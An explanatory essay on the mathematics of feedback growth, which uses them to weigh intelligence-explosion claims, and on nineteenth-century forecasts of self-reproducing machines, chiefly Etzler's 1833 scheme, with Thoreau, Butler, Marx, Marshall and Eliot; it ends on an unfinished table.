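# Nineteenth-century forecasts of self-multiplying machines and the physical limits of feedback-driven growth

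## How growth by feedback works and what can limit it

A feedback loop is a process whose output adds to its capacity to produce more. Rabbits have offspring that also breed, savings earn interest that itself earns interest, and a workshop that builds machine tools can use them to build more. Since the 1830s, people have forecast that machines which make machines would multiply or improve at a runaway pace.

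The modern form of the forecast concerns AI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. How earlier feedback loops behaved, and what slowed them, bears on whether Good's certainty is justified.

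The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues gave an unusually pure example of such growth in 1960, using people instead of machines. Their paper in *Science* dated the end of the world to Friday 13 November 2026. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, recounts that they fitted a curve to 24 historical estimates of world population and found that growth was accelerating. The population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960. On their curve it would double in five years by 2016 and in six months by the end of 2025, and it would be infinite on the last day. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, chosen because it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the formula had an error of five and a half years either way. The curve was serious, and according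 to the historian Alan MacEachern it gave fairly accurate totals until about 1993, but then it failed. The day has now passed with a little over 8 billion people alive and many countries worried about too few births.

So a curve can fit two thousand years of estimates and predict the next three decades fairly well, yet still be badly wrong about the long-term path.

### More machines and better machines

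The phrase "machines that make machines" covers two feedback loops that people often confuse. In reproduction, machines make more machines of the same kind, as when a lathe cuts the parts for another lathe no better than itself. In improvement, machines make better machines, as when the new lathe is more accurate than the old one. Either loop can occur without the other. A factory could copy itself for a century without its machines getting any better, and a laboratory could greatly improve a single instrument without ever having a second.

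For reproduction, let K be the stock of machines, p the number of machines that each one builds in a year, and d the share of the stock that wears out in a year. The stock then changes at the rate

dK/dt = (p − d)K

Growth is proportional to the stock itself, so the percentage rate stays constant. That is exponential growth, and its doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by (p − d). With p = 0.8 and d = 0.1 the net rate is 0.7 a year and the stock doubles in 0.99 years. A hundred machines become about 110,000 in ten years and 120 million in twenty. If p drops to 0.2 the doubling time stretches to seven years, and at p = 0.1 the machines only replace their own losses. (The tenfold yearly multiplication that J. A. Etzler promised in 1833 needs a net rate of about 2.3, or a doubling every sixteen weeks.)

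A machine that builds 0.8 of a machine a year takes fifteen months to build another like itself, which is called its payback time. The doubling time above is shorter because the equation counts a half-built machine as doing half a machine's work. Real half-built machines do no work, so the equation somewhat overstates the pace of growth.

For improvement, let A measure how good the machines are, and write

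dA/dt = cA^(1+e)

where c is a constant and e is simply an exponent, not the 2.718 of natural logarithms. Dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate of cA^e, and everything turns on the sign of e. If e is zero, A^e is always 1 and the rate is steady. If e is positive, better machines improve faster in percentage terms. With e negative, each gain makes the next one proportionally slower. More exactly, every doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^e, so the next doubling takes 2^(−e) times as long as the last. Suppose the first doubling takes four years:

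| e | Years taken by successive doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 … | infinitely many doublings within 8 years |
| 0.5 | 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4 … | infinitely many doublings within 13.7 years |
| 0 | 4, 4, 4, 4 … | exponential growth |
| −0.5 | 4, 5.7, 8, 11.3 … | endless growth, ever slower in percentage terms |
| −1 | 4, 8, 16, 32 … | a straight line |

The top two rows show hyperbolic growth. To find when such a curve becomes infinite, the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) separates the variables to get A^−(1+e) dA = c dt, then integrates. From a starting level A₀, the curve becomes infinite after a finite time, 1/(ecA₀^e). Von Foerster's population curve has the same form with e very close to 1, so its doubling time is always about half the time left before it becomes infinite. In 2016, with about ten years left, the curve's doubling time was therefore about five years.

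Good's argument does not determine e, because machines could keep designing better machines in every row of the table, including the last. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, uses the same equation (writing r for 1 + e) and offers one explanation of the exponent, adapted from the economist Charles Jones's model of research. More efficient software lets a fixed stock of chips run more AI researchers, and doubling efficiency doubles the research workforce. Doubling the workforce less than doubles progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work, and the model represents this with an exponent λ, which is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, at a rate β. In this model e = λ − β, which can be positive or negative, so economists have tried to estimate it for AI research.

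A 2018 post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy disputed on this ground the claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Over more than thirty years, computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially, but the Elo ratings of chess programs, the standard measure of playing strength, rose only linearly. If designing machines resembles chess, the post argued, intelligence will grow barely faster than linearly and there will be no explosion.

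The chess example is weaker than it looks. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64 per cent of the time, whatever the level of the players, so each further 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8. Elo is a logarithmic scale, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, and the same chess programs improved exponentially if one counts the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Taking logarithms turns e = 0 into e = −1 without changing anything about the machines. Returns to machine design may well diminish, but a straight line on a chart is poor evidence of it until somebody has justified the scale. (Whether a curve reaches infinity in finite time is sturdier: if a quantity does, so does its logarithm.)

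### Adding a ceiling

Suppose the world has room, or ore, or customers for only L machines. The simplest way to write this is to multiply the reproduction equation by the share of room still free:

dK/dt = (p − d)K(1 − K/L)

While K is small, the last factor is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential. The number of machines added each year peaks when K reaches half of L, then shrinks, and the stock levels off just below L. This S-shaped pattern is called logistic growth. Bacteria are a familiar example. Math Insight's *Developing a logistic model to describe bacteria growth* works through measurements in which an exponential fits the first 64 minutes well, but the count at 80 minutes falls below it, probably because the population was starting to exhaust the resources around it.

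Before the bend, the ceiling is nearly invisible. Start again with 100 machines and a net rate of 0.7, and compare a world without a ceiling to two worlds whose ceilings differ a hundredfold:

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 100 million | Ceiling of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,644 | 1,644 | 1,642 |
| 6 | 6,669 | 6,668 | 6,625 |
| 8 | 27,043 | 27,035 | 26,333 |
| 12 | 445,000 | 443,000 | 308,000 |
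| 16 | 7.3 million | 6.8 million | 880,000 |
| 20 | 120 million | 55 million | 992,000 |

At year 6 the stock has grown 66-fold and the three columns agree to within one per cent. The percentage shortfall below the exponential is almost exactly the share of the ceiling already used up, so an observer whose counts are off by 5 per cent has little evidence of the ceiling until about year 9. The curve passes its midpoint at year 13.

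Fitting a logistic curve to the early numbers does not solve this problem. *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025) describes a simulation in which the data are logistic, with a true ceiling of 1 and a little noise. The fitting software failed to find an answer with 16 points from the far left of the curve, and again with points running up to the midpoint. It returned ceilings only when given data from well past the midpoint, at first anywhere between 0.83 and 1.70, and with later data between 0.90 and 1.18. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain that the fit fails because early data carry plenty of information about the growth rate and almost none about the braking term. They also construct curves that are perfectly exponential up to half their ceiling. Even infinitely many perfect measurements taken below that point could not show whether such a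 curve has a low ceiling or a high one.

This is a problem for sceptics as much as for enthusiasts. Sandberg and colleagues found that logistic curves fitted too early tend to put the midpoint near the date of the forecast and the ceiling at about twice the current level, whatever their true values.

A recent dispute over AI shows the difficulty in current data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures each system's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time, and found that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to the same data and got a midpoint of 6 June 2025, which had already passed when they wrote in February 2026. Early fits tend to put the midpoint in the recent past like this. Their curve had the smaller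 squared error, but METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors are therefore not directly comparable, and that the data alone cannot rule out either shape. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a critical reanalysis from October 2026, still describes METR's plotted trend as exponential.

Ge and colleagues argue that if overall ability is the product of several technologies, each with its own S-curve, one can grow rapidly as another levels off, and the total keeps looking roughly exponential as long as new technologies keep arriving. In AI and well beyond it, a limit on one design, such as the best possible silicon chip, therefore need not limit overall ability.

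### Speed limits and missing inputs

A feedback loop can also grow more slowly than forecast while it is still far from its ceiling. If a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl of feedback builds in steps of about a tenth of a second, because sound takes that long to cross the gap, however powerful the amplifier. This delay imposes a speed limit, which is a bound on how fast something can grow, regardless of how close it is to its ceiling.

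*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* bases its argument on the same delay, which it calls the generation time, the time one trip around the loop takes. The smooth equations above set this delay to zero. For example, if dA/dt = A² and A starts at 2, A reaches infinity after half a unit of time. If the improvement instead arrives in rounds, each lasting one full unit and adding A² to A, the values run 2, 6, 42, 1,806, then about 3.3 million. A grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite, because only finitely many rounds fit into any finite time. To reach infinity, the rounds would have to shrink towards zero length quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Rising growth rates therefore do not prove that growth is hyperbolic. A quantity that grows 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after could continue that pattern forever without becoming infinite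 at any finite time.

According to the paper, it is very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. Rewriting the software around an AI model can take seconds, but designing a better training run takes months, and replacing the current method of printing chips might take decades. If generations stop getting shorter and each multiplies ability by the same factor, growth that looked hyperbolic becomes exponential, and later flattens if it reaches a ceiling. Progress could still be fast, since research sped up by a constant factor of ten would produce a decade of progress every year.

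A loop may also depend on something it cannot make for itself. Suppose each machine in the earlier example needs one precision bearing that the machines cannot produce, and outside suppliers deliver 1,000 a year. The supply of bearings starts to limit growth once there are 1,250 machines. From then on, at most 1,000 machines are added each year while a tenth of the stock wears out, so the stock grows more and more slowly and levels off near 10,000. The bearing is now the bottleneck, the scarce input that limits output when all the others are plentiful. If its supply grows by 3 per cent a year, the stock of machines will eventually grow by 3 per cent a year too, however quickly they could otherwise copy themselves. Designers of self-replicating factories call the share of its own parts, energy, work and information that a system can supply its closure. A factory with 99 per cent closure can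 still stall if it cannot get the remaining 1 per cent from outside.

The plateau at 10,000 machines doubles if the supply of bearings doubles, so it is not a true ceiling, although it looks like one on a graph. This distinction matters when judging old forecasts. A true ceiling makes a forecast of endless growth permanently false, while a speed limit may only make it premature. A forecast that failed because an input was missing can come true much later, once someone provides that input.

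World population seems to be a case of a missing input. Growth peaked in the 1960s and then slowed because people chose to have fewer children, not because of famine or lack of space. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for this possibility. In *1960*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2019) interprets the slowdown as a broken loop. In his account, more people had meant faster technical progress, which had supported still more people, until progress stopped leading to extra people. He suggests that AI might close the loop again by turning money directly into researchers.

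## Etzler's plan for machines that would multiply tenfold a year

John Adolphus Etzler, a German born in 1791 who emigrated to the United States in the 1820s, produced the clearest nineteenth-century scheme for machines that reproduce. His book *The Paradise within the Reach of All Men, without Labour* (Pittsburgh, 1833) promised that within ten years everyone could live among palaces and gardens and have everything they wanted without working or paying for it. Wind, tide, waves and sunlight would drive machines that did all the labour, and the first machines would make the rest.

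Etzler began with power because he thought it was the hard part. He warned that no mechanism can create power, and that inventors who looked for a machine that ran on nothing had wasted their time and money. Once nature supplies enough power, he wrote, finding tools to apply it is "but a matter of human contrivance". He reasoned that if ten horses can move a ton, nobody would wonder that a hundred can.

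### Power from wind, tide and sun

Etzler based his estimate of wind power on Dutch windmills. A mill with four sails, each thirty feet by eight, averaged eight horsepower. He halved the sail area because the sails meet the wind at an angle, which gave one horsepower for every 60 square feet, and then allowed 100 square feet per horsepower to be cautious. At that rate, a line of sails 200 feet high and a mile long would yield 10,000 horsepower. He imagined one such line for every square mile of the globe, oceans included. Counting ten men to a horse, he put the total at 80,000 times the work of everyone on Earth.

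The measure is too generous because a windmill draws power from the whole circle that its sails sweep. For the Dutch mill, that is about 2,800 square feet, or 350 square feet per horsepower. This correction cuts 80,000 to about 23,000, which is still more than the eighth of his original total that Etzler was content to use. His spacing is a bigger problem. Each line of sails takes energy out of the wind and leaves less for the next, but he assumed that the wind would recover within a mile. His global figure is about 1,500 terawatts (a terawatt is a million million watts), roughly as much as sunlight puts into the winds at all heights together, so no set of sails near the ground could collect it.

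Etzler estimated the power of the tide by the number of men needed to move the same water. He calculated that it would take 240,000 men, working in shifts, to empty and refill one square mile of sea to a depth of ten feet in time with the ebb and flood. A strip 100 miles wide along 3,000 miles of American coast would therefore supply the power of 72 billion men. This estimate is also too high, because it equals about 2 terawatts, more than half of what the tides dissipate in all the world's oceans.

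Etzler promised natural powers a million times greater than human muscle. Sunlight, which he proposed to concentrate on boilers with mirrors, best supports that claim. He calculated that the world's 500 million workers, allowing for rest, supplied about 25 million horsepower, or 19 gigawatts. The Earth's surface absorbs more than four million times that much power from sunlight. His detailed sums were often wrong, but he was right that natural flows of energy are far greater than anything people could supply by hand.

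He also saw that these flows are irregular, and proposed to store their energy. Wind would pump water up to a high pond, and the water would run down through a wheel whenever the machines needed power. Pumped-storage power stations work this way today. But storing one month's output from a single mile-long line of sails, in a pond 100 metres up and 10 metres deep, would take a pond covering three quarters of a square mile. Etzler spoke of calms lasting "many months", which would require even more storage. He hoped to find natural valleys that could hold the water, and to float rafts of soil on it to avoid losing farmland.

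### Moulds and the tenfold year

Etzler wanted a few general-purpose machines and goods simple enough for them to make, because mechanising the trades of his day one by one would need a separate automaton for every small task. One machine would clear trees and stones from the land and level it. With small alterations, it would also sow, reap and grind the crop. Builders would cast houses in huge pieces from clay or ground stone and fuse them under burning mirrors. Clothes would come from plant fibres glued into sheets.

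Etzler's machines would come from moulds. Taylor's *Afterword* (2024), a supplement to a history of ideas about self-reproducing machines, quotes the central passage, in which Etzler says that the only expense would be for the first simple machines and the first moulds. After that, the machines would make both "without any labor or expense". Taylor points out that it is unclear how a machine could hold a mould of itself. A group of machines might avoid this problem if each carried moulds for different parts and at least one of them assembled the results. Etzler described no such assembler and wrote that the finished pieces would "require but transporting and putting them together".

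Etzler calculated a growth rate from this in his financial plan. Investors put up 200,000 to 300,000 dollars for a first establishment serving 3,000 or 4,000 people, and spend the first year preparing it. In the second year one man with the machinery does the work of a thousand, which earns 200,000 dollars at 200 dollars for a man's yearly labour. That year the machinery also makes nine more like itself, which Etzler called "a comparatively small object". There are ten establishments in the third year, 100 in the fourth and 1,000 in the fifth, when they bring in 200 million dollars, or a thousand dollars for each dollar invested.

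If the schedule continued, there would be 100 million establishments in the tenth year. Ten full years of tenfold growth, ending in the twelfth year, would multiply the first machine by ten thousand million. Etzler put the world's population at about 1,000 million. Roughly 300,000 establishments would have served everyone, and his schedule passes that number in the eighth year.

Nine copies a year means one every 41 days. Etzler offered no measurement or design in support of the nine. The result depends on it less than one might expect:

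| Copies each machine makes in a year | Machines in year 10 | Year in which they pass 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100 million | 8 |
| 1 | 256 | 21 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 72 |

Even if each machine had taken a whole year to copy itself, the plan would still have supplied the world in about two decades. An exaggerated rate of copying therefore cannot by itself explain why the plan failed, because it needed only a machine that could copy itself, even slowly.

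The plan's finances are also flawed. Unless the machine had a great deal of spare capacity, Etzler seems to count each year of its work twice, once for the goods it makes for sale and again for the nine copies it builds. He set aside the revenue of the early years for raw materials, about 22,000 dollars for each new establishment, so a copy had to cost around a tenth as much as the original. He also kept prices fixed as output grew rapidly. In the tenth year the establishments would need to sell every person on Earth goods worth a hundred years' wages, although Etzler predicts in the same book that such machines would drive the price of labour almost to nothing.

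### Thoreau's review

The ten years had passed by the time Henry David Thoreau (1843) reviewed the second English edition in *Paradise (to be) Regained*. Much of the review is teasing, but Thoreau took the physics seriously. He accepted that the wind offered an "almost incalculable power", called it a Niagara in the air, and said people made little use of it. He repeated the tidal calculation without objecting to it.

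He did doubt Etzler's estimate of how much wind power equals one horse. He suspected that a loaded wagon with a sail ten feet square would not travel as far in a year as a horse could pull it. The sail's area is exactly the 100 square feet that Etzler equated with one horse. The doubt was justified, although the wagon is a harsh test of a windmill because it can hardly move against the wind.

Thoreau's best objection concerned the waves. Etzler had used averages for wind and tide, but for waves he took the extreme height of twenty feet, and arrived at a power 3,000 times that of the tide and 100 times that of the wind. Thoreau observed that the wind produces the waves, and does so at a disadvantage. The waves therefore cannot carry more energy than the wind gave them. Etzler himself had said in his introduction that the power of wind already included that of the waves.

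Thoreau noted that there were "no signs of Eden yet" because the money to begin was lacking. He thought the two main difficulties were getting machinery to apply the power successfully and getting people to apply themselves to the work with faith. He considered the second infinitely harder and thought it would stretch Etzler's ten years to at least ten thousand. He also claimed that machinery can never make any really important work easier, which was false, as the cotton mills of 1843 showed. His deeper complaint was moral, because the book aimed at comfort and he thought people had to reform themselves first.

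Thoreau repeated Etzler's figure of 200 million dollars but left out the tenfold multiplication that produces it. He came closest to discussing the mechanism in a joke. Etzler had said that mirror-heated foundries would need no labour except to make the first moulds, supervise the gathering of the metal and take the finished articles away. Thoreau replied that, alas, in the present state of science we must take the finished articles away. The joke points to a real gap in the plan, because the foundries still needed people.

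### The trials of the Satellite

Etzler published more detailed designs in 1841, in *The New World or Mechanical System*. The main one was the Satellite, an all-purpose farm machine driven from a distance by a stationary power source. In a letter of November 1843, reprinted in Libertarian Labyrinth's *John Adolphus Etzler and Andreas Bernardus Smolnikar*, he calculated that a frame one rod (sixteen and a half feet) wide, moving at two miles an hour, would plough four acres an hour. Running day and night for a hundred days, it would cover nearly 10,000 acres, with three men taking turns to supervise.

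Etzler's arithmetic is correct, but it covers only the area ploughed and leaves out the force needed to pull the ploughs. An ordinary plough of the period took two horses and turned a furrow about nine inches wide, so a frame one rod wide does the work of about 22 ploughs and 44 horses. That takes 4,400 square feet of sail by Etzler's measure and about 15,500 by the corrected one, not counting power lost in transmission to the field.

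In the first known attempt to use Etzler's design, a religious community at Limestone, Pennsylvania, with about twenty working men and 10,000 acres, built a machine for pulling trees up by the roots. According to an 1844 report in the same Libertarian Labyrinth collection, the machine failed in its first experiment, in October, because the builders had used wood in some parts that needed iron. They expected to fix this and were looking for a loan of 5,000 dollars.

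An Oxfordshire engineer built a version of the Satellite, called the Iron Slave, which went on public trial near Bicester in October 1845. The machine used steam power instead of wind and was designed to work at three miles an hour, but it could not plough fast enough. Nobody established why, though contemporaries suggested too little coal, too little time to raise steam, or a fault inside the machine. Spectators did see power transmitted from a fixed point to a machine that one man could steer in any direction, which many engineers had thought impossible.

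Antoni's *A Counterfeit Utopia* (2013) describes a demonstration to a drunken crowd, whereas Macdaniel's *Etzler's Machinery* (November 1845), drawing on a London newspaper, reports a success with one of Etzler's machines, probably at the same trial. Both accounts can be fair, because the Iron Slave showed that the steering and transmission could work but failed as a plough. The trial did not test whether machines could multiply, since an engineer and his workmen had built this one in the ordinary way.

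### The colony in Venezuela

By then Etzler was raising money for a settlement in the tropics. He and Conrad Stollmeyer, an anti-slavery campaigner, had founded the Tropical Emigration Society in London in 1844, and the Venezuelan government had offered land. Working people bought shares at a pound each, more than 1,500 of them by 1845, on the understanding that the Satellite would do most of the farming. Two ships carried 60 and 193 settlers across the Atlantic that year. They ended up on a beach with few provisions and suffered from hunger and disease. Taylor's *Afterword* reports at least 23 deaths, about one settler in eleven. The settlement collapsed in 1846, and many of the survivors moved to Trinidad.

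Historians disagree about how far Etzler was to blame for the disaster in Venezuela. In *The Great Delusion* (2008), Stoll calls him a "trickster scientist" whose blueprints were obscure even when detailed, and holds him squarely responsible because he knew little about conditions in Venezuela and took little interest in the daily running of the venture. James McIntyre disputes that account in his 2021 doctoral thesis, using many previously unknown documents, and traces Etzler to London and Bogotá after the collapse. Taylor finds McIntyre's challenge convincing but does not say which of Stoll's charges it overturns. McIntyre also read a draft of Taylor's account, so the endorsement is not wholly independent.

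An earlier account by the engineer John Roebling, who later designed the Brooklyn Bridge, does not support the view of Etzler as either a fraud or a capable leader. Roebling had led a party of German emigrants to America with Etzler in 1831 and quarrelled with him on the voyage. In a letter that Antoni quotes, Roebling still had the highest opinion of Etzler's "mind and heart", but thought him stubborn, offensive to everyone and no businessman. That was fourteen years before the ships sailed for Venezuela, so the letter cannot show who failed to provide for the settlers.

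The colony's collapse is also weak evidence about the machines, because the colonists were hungry and sick on a beach and would have been in trouble even with a plough that worked.

### From abundant power to working machines

Etzler expected losses but thought the supply of power was large enough to absorb them. Even if friction took half the power or more, he wrote, there was no need to economise with such an immensity. Losses matter, however, because wind power is diffuse and must be collected. Every extra horsepower needs more sail and more frame, which the machines must make before they can multiply. A mile-long line of sails on his plan already has 23 acres of surface.

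Etzler's machines would also have to be heavy, because he meant to use the whole power of any wind, whereas millers take in sail during a gale for fear of wrecking the mill. The push of the wind grows with the square of its speed, so a sail that has to stand in a wind five times the average speed must bear 25 times the push of an average wind. Each machine would therefore need enough material to survive the worst storm, even though its output would depend on ordinary weather.

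Etzler wanted tidal machinery to work land several miles from the shore through mechanical connections, which in the 1830s meant ropes, rods, shafts or channels of water. If friction equals half its weight, a mile of iron rope weighing one kilogram per metre absorbs nearly ten horsepower when dragged over the ground at two miles an hour, before it has turned any soil. Rollers reduce the friction, but each pulley and gear loses some power, and a chain of ten stages that each pass on 80 per cent delivers only 11 per cent at the far end.

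Friction, weight and distance lengthen the payback time but don't prevent growth. As the table shows, a machine a ninth as productive as Etzler's would still have spread across the world in a generation. But Etzler had no way for the machines to make every part and assemble them. A mould can shape a part, but a working machine also needs the right material in each place, surfaces that fit, and somebody to join the parts. Suppose that ten people could assemble one establishment in a year. The nine copies made in the second year would need 90 people, and the 900,000 made in the seventh would need nine million, so the number of trained fitters would also have to grow tenfold a year.

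Etzler's machines therefore had very low closure, and skilled human work was the bottleneck. At the outset, he had made the powers his main subject and dismissed the question of how to apply them as "but of secondary importance". Modern estimates of solar-powered replication also start from abundant sunlight, but they have to account for the machinery that captures it and the time that machinery takes to build more of itself.

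## How far other nineteenth-century writers shared the expectation

Etzler promised his new world within ten years. The failure of that prediction counts against forecasts of runaway machines in general if many of his contemporaries shared his expectation, but mostly against Etzler if he was nearly alone. Several better-known writers between the 1790s and the 1870s discussed machines that improve without end or make other machines, but few of them were making a forecast.

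### Godwin, Disraeli and Marx

The philosopher William Godwin, in *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), looked at the mills, weaving engines and steam engines of his day and asked, "Who shall say where this species of improvement must stop?" He kept the passage almost word for word in the third edition in 1798. He was writing about cooperation, which he considered an evil because it makes people arrange their lives around one another's convenience. Cutting a canal or sailing a ship took many people, and he hoped machinery would let one person do such jobs. He wondered whether one performer could replace an orchestra, and he thought that a plough might work a field without supervision and that manual labour might come to an end.

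Godwin asked whether the improvement of machines had a limit, and he could not see one. He did not say how fast they would improve, and he gave no date more specific than "hereafter". Nor did he suggest that machines would build or improve one another. In his account people supply the inventions, so there is no feedback loop.

Benjamin Disraeli, the future prime minister, came closer to the mechanism in his novel *Coningsby* (1844). *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of the history that Taylor's *Afterword* supplements, quotes the narrator on Manchester's machinery, which seems to breathe, move and have a voice. The narrator calls the sight of machines making machines the "mystery of mysteries" and says it prompts "curious, and even awful, speculation", but he does not say what the speculation is. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) cites the passage as a sign that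 people were beginning to appreciate the "self-amplifying potential" of machines. The passage is better evidence of wonder, because a visitor can marvel at one machine making another without expecting their numbers to grow explosively.

Karl Marx described the same fact soberly in the first volume of *Capital* (1867). Large-scale industry, he wrote, became self-supporting only once it built machines with machines. While craftsmen made machines by hand, machinery could spread no faster than the number of craftsmen grew, which was slowly, because the work was almost an art. A shortage of skilled fitters would have held back Etzler's machines in the same way. Once machines made machinery, and coal, iron and transport had changed to match, Marx thought factory production could expand "by leaps and bounds" until it ran short of raw materials or buyers.

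This passage describes a feedback loop and identifies its bottlenecks, and it is the most exact account any of these writers gave. But Marx was describing an existing industry that still employed great numbers of people. He expected its sudden expansions to end in glutted markets and slumps rather than runaway growth.

### Butler's argument

Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) gave writers a way to explain how machines that make machines could also improve. In 1860 his American colleague Asa Gray illustrated natural selection by imagining boats that could "engender". Their small variations would pass to later boats, and the best for each purpose would survive. Gray used the boats only as an illustration and did not suggest that real ones would ever breed.

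Samuel Butler, a Cambridge graduate who was farming sheep in New Zealand, took the comparison much further. He published *Darwin Among the Machines* under a pseudonym in the Christchurch *Press* on 13 June 1863. In a later preface to *Erewhon*, he recalled writing it before any other part of that novel. In the novel, published in 1872, the narrator visits a hidden country that has destroyed most of its machines, and he translates the treatise that persuaded its people to do so.

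Butler's argument starts from how quickly machines had developed. In the 1863 letter he traced all machinery back to the lever and compared the lever with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship of the time. Machines had developed that far while plants and animals had hardly changed. He attributed this to human choice, which did for machines what natural selection does for living things, but faster and with more mistakes. The treatise in *Erewhon* supposes that conscious beings have existed for some twenty million years and contrasts this with what machines have achieved in the last thousand. Progress much faster than evolution can still be far slower than Etzler's schedule. The comparison also doesn't show that machines were improving at an increasing rate, because steady improvement would outpace evolution too.

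Butler next wrote, in 1863, that machinery was already producing other machinery, "often after its own kind". He was less clear about where this would lead. He wrote that the birth of machines would always remain in human hands, but a few sentences later he allowed that they might eventually develop reproductive organs, since people had an interest in giving them some. He still considered the courtship of steam engines "very remote".

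In *Erewhon* Butler argues that machines may be able to reproduce even though no machine makes a copy of itself. He gives examples from biology. Red clover cannot set seed without the bumblebee, yet nobody denies that clover reproduces. Most ants never breed, but their colony still reproduces. He calls a complicated machine "a city or society", because specialised makers produce each part of a steam engine and others put the parts together.

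This is the strongest part of the argument, and a small example bears it out. Suppose that each lathe builds 0.8 of a planing machine a year but no lathes, and each planing machine builds 0.2 of a lathe but no planing machines. With x lathes and y planing machines, and ignoring wear,

dx/dt = 0.2y and dy/dt = 0.8x

The mixture settles at two planing machines for every lathe. Both kinds then grow at a yearly rate equal to the square root of 0.2 × 0.8, which is 0.4, and double every 1.7 years. Growth is exponential, although no machine copies itself, because each kind makes the other. If the planing machines stopped making lathes, the number of lathes would stay fixed and the number of planing machines would grow only linearly.

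In 1872 people still did many of the steps needed to make new machines, and Butler compared them to the bees that pollinate clover. The comparison supports his argument that machines can reproduce, but it works against any forecast of speed. Clover cannot spread faster than bees can pollinate it, and machines that need people to assemble, feed and repair them cannot multiply faster than those people can work. The treatise concedes that machines have only the germ of a true reproductive system, and wonders how much simpler and better organised it might become in another hundred thousand years, or in twenty thousand. Even the shorter period is two thousand times the ten years Etzler allowed himself.

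### How far Butler was joking

Taken literally, the 1863 letter shows that Butler was extremely confident machines would one day rule the world. He wrote that "no person of a truly philosophic mind can for a moment question" it, which is as sure as Good's "unquestionably" a century later. But he placed the event "in the course of ages", and the letter is full of jokes. His example of a useless organ inherited from an ancestor is the little knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe. He ends by calling for war to the death against every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, humanity is already enslaved.

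Two years later Butler argued the opposite in *Lucubratio Ebria* (roughly, "tipsy night-time study"), reprinted in his *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). He called it "a mistake" to treat machines as living things and expect them to triumph, and he blamed the mistake on "a previous correspondent of this paper", meaning himself. He now described machines as extra limbs for people, and a railway train as a foot that five hundred people could own at once. This retraction is also hard to take at face value, because he introduces it as a vision that came with a glass of hot whisky and water.

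In *Erewhon*, one philosopher warns against machines and another argues that they are simply extra limbs for humans. The country sides with the first and destroys every invention of the previous 271 years.

Some reviewers thought that the chapters were making fun of Darwin. Butler denied it in the preface to the second edition, where he called them an example of the "specious misuse of analogy" and hinted that his target was a different book. *Babbage Meets Darwin* nevertheless treats the passages as Butler's own thinking because they grew out of his earlier articles. That is a weak reason, since the articles contradict each other. The novelist E. M. Forster, who admired Butler, thought he had deliberately mixed the actual with the impossible until readers could not tell them apart. Butler reworked the idea for nine years but never turned it into a prediction that anybody could check.

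### Marshall and Eliot

Alfred Marshall, later a leading economist, wrote "Ye Machine" in about 1867 for a discussion club in Cambridge. He wanted to know how much of the mind had a mechanical explanation. *Babbage Meets Darwin* describes his design for a machine with sensors and a brain made of wheels. The machine learns by association. When two wheels turn together, it joins them with a loose band, which tightens with each repetition until turning one wheel turns the other.

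Marshall then supposed that the machine "might make others like itself". The copies would differ slightly by accident, those best at finding fuel would run longest, and natural selection would improve the line. He also imagined a very powerful machine that discovered laws unknown to people and dug its own coal where nobody knew there was any. Unlike in Etzler's plan, reproduction here leads to improvement, but it does so through accidental differences selected over many generations, whereas Good's machine designs its successor on purpose. Marshall gave no rate or date for reproduction or improvement. His small audience included the philosopher Henry Sidgwick and the logician John Venn. The paper was not published until 1994, so it cannot have shaped what the public expected.

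George Eliot's "Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter in *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), is a comic dialogue about automation. The narrator has seen a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and rejects the light ones, and he fears that such devices will replace people. His optimistic friend Trost replies that machines are extensions of the human body and depend on people to build, feed and read them. The narrator asks why machines should not acquire "self-supply, self-repair, and reproduction" as they need less attention. He suggests that a thinker able to see ahead "a thousand years or so" might picture a parliament of machines with excellent manners. People would lose their work and then their strength, until only unconscious machines were left.

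When Trost asks whose premises these are, Eliot's narrator answers that they seem to be flying about in the air with other germs. Taylor and Dorin quote that reply and conclude that such topics were "very much in the air" by the late 1800s. The narrator then adds, "Nobody really holds them." He compares them to walking on one's head for a show, and real belief to running from an explosion. The passage is evidence that people discussed the idea, but also that Eliot did not think they believed it.

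Eliot may not have reached the idea of self-reproducing machines independently. Butler complained that she had "cribbed" *Erewhon*, and if he was right, two of the century's best-known discussions of such machines originated with him. *Babbage Meets Darwin* considers it perfectly possible that she reached the idea herself, since she had read Darwin within days of publication and her partner, George Henry Lewes, was writing about whether animals are machines.

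### How common the belief was

Sorted by what they were trying to do, the writers fall into four groups:

| Kind of writing | Writer | When it would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast with a date | Etzler, 1833 | within ten years |
| Speculation without a date | Godwin, 1793 | "hereafter" |
| | Marshall, about 1867 | not stated |
| Satire | Butler, 1863 and 1872 | "in the course of ages"; perhaps 20,000 or 100,000 years |
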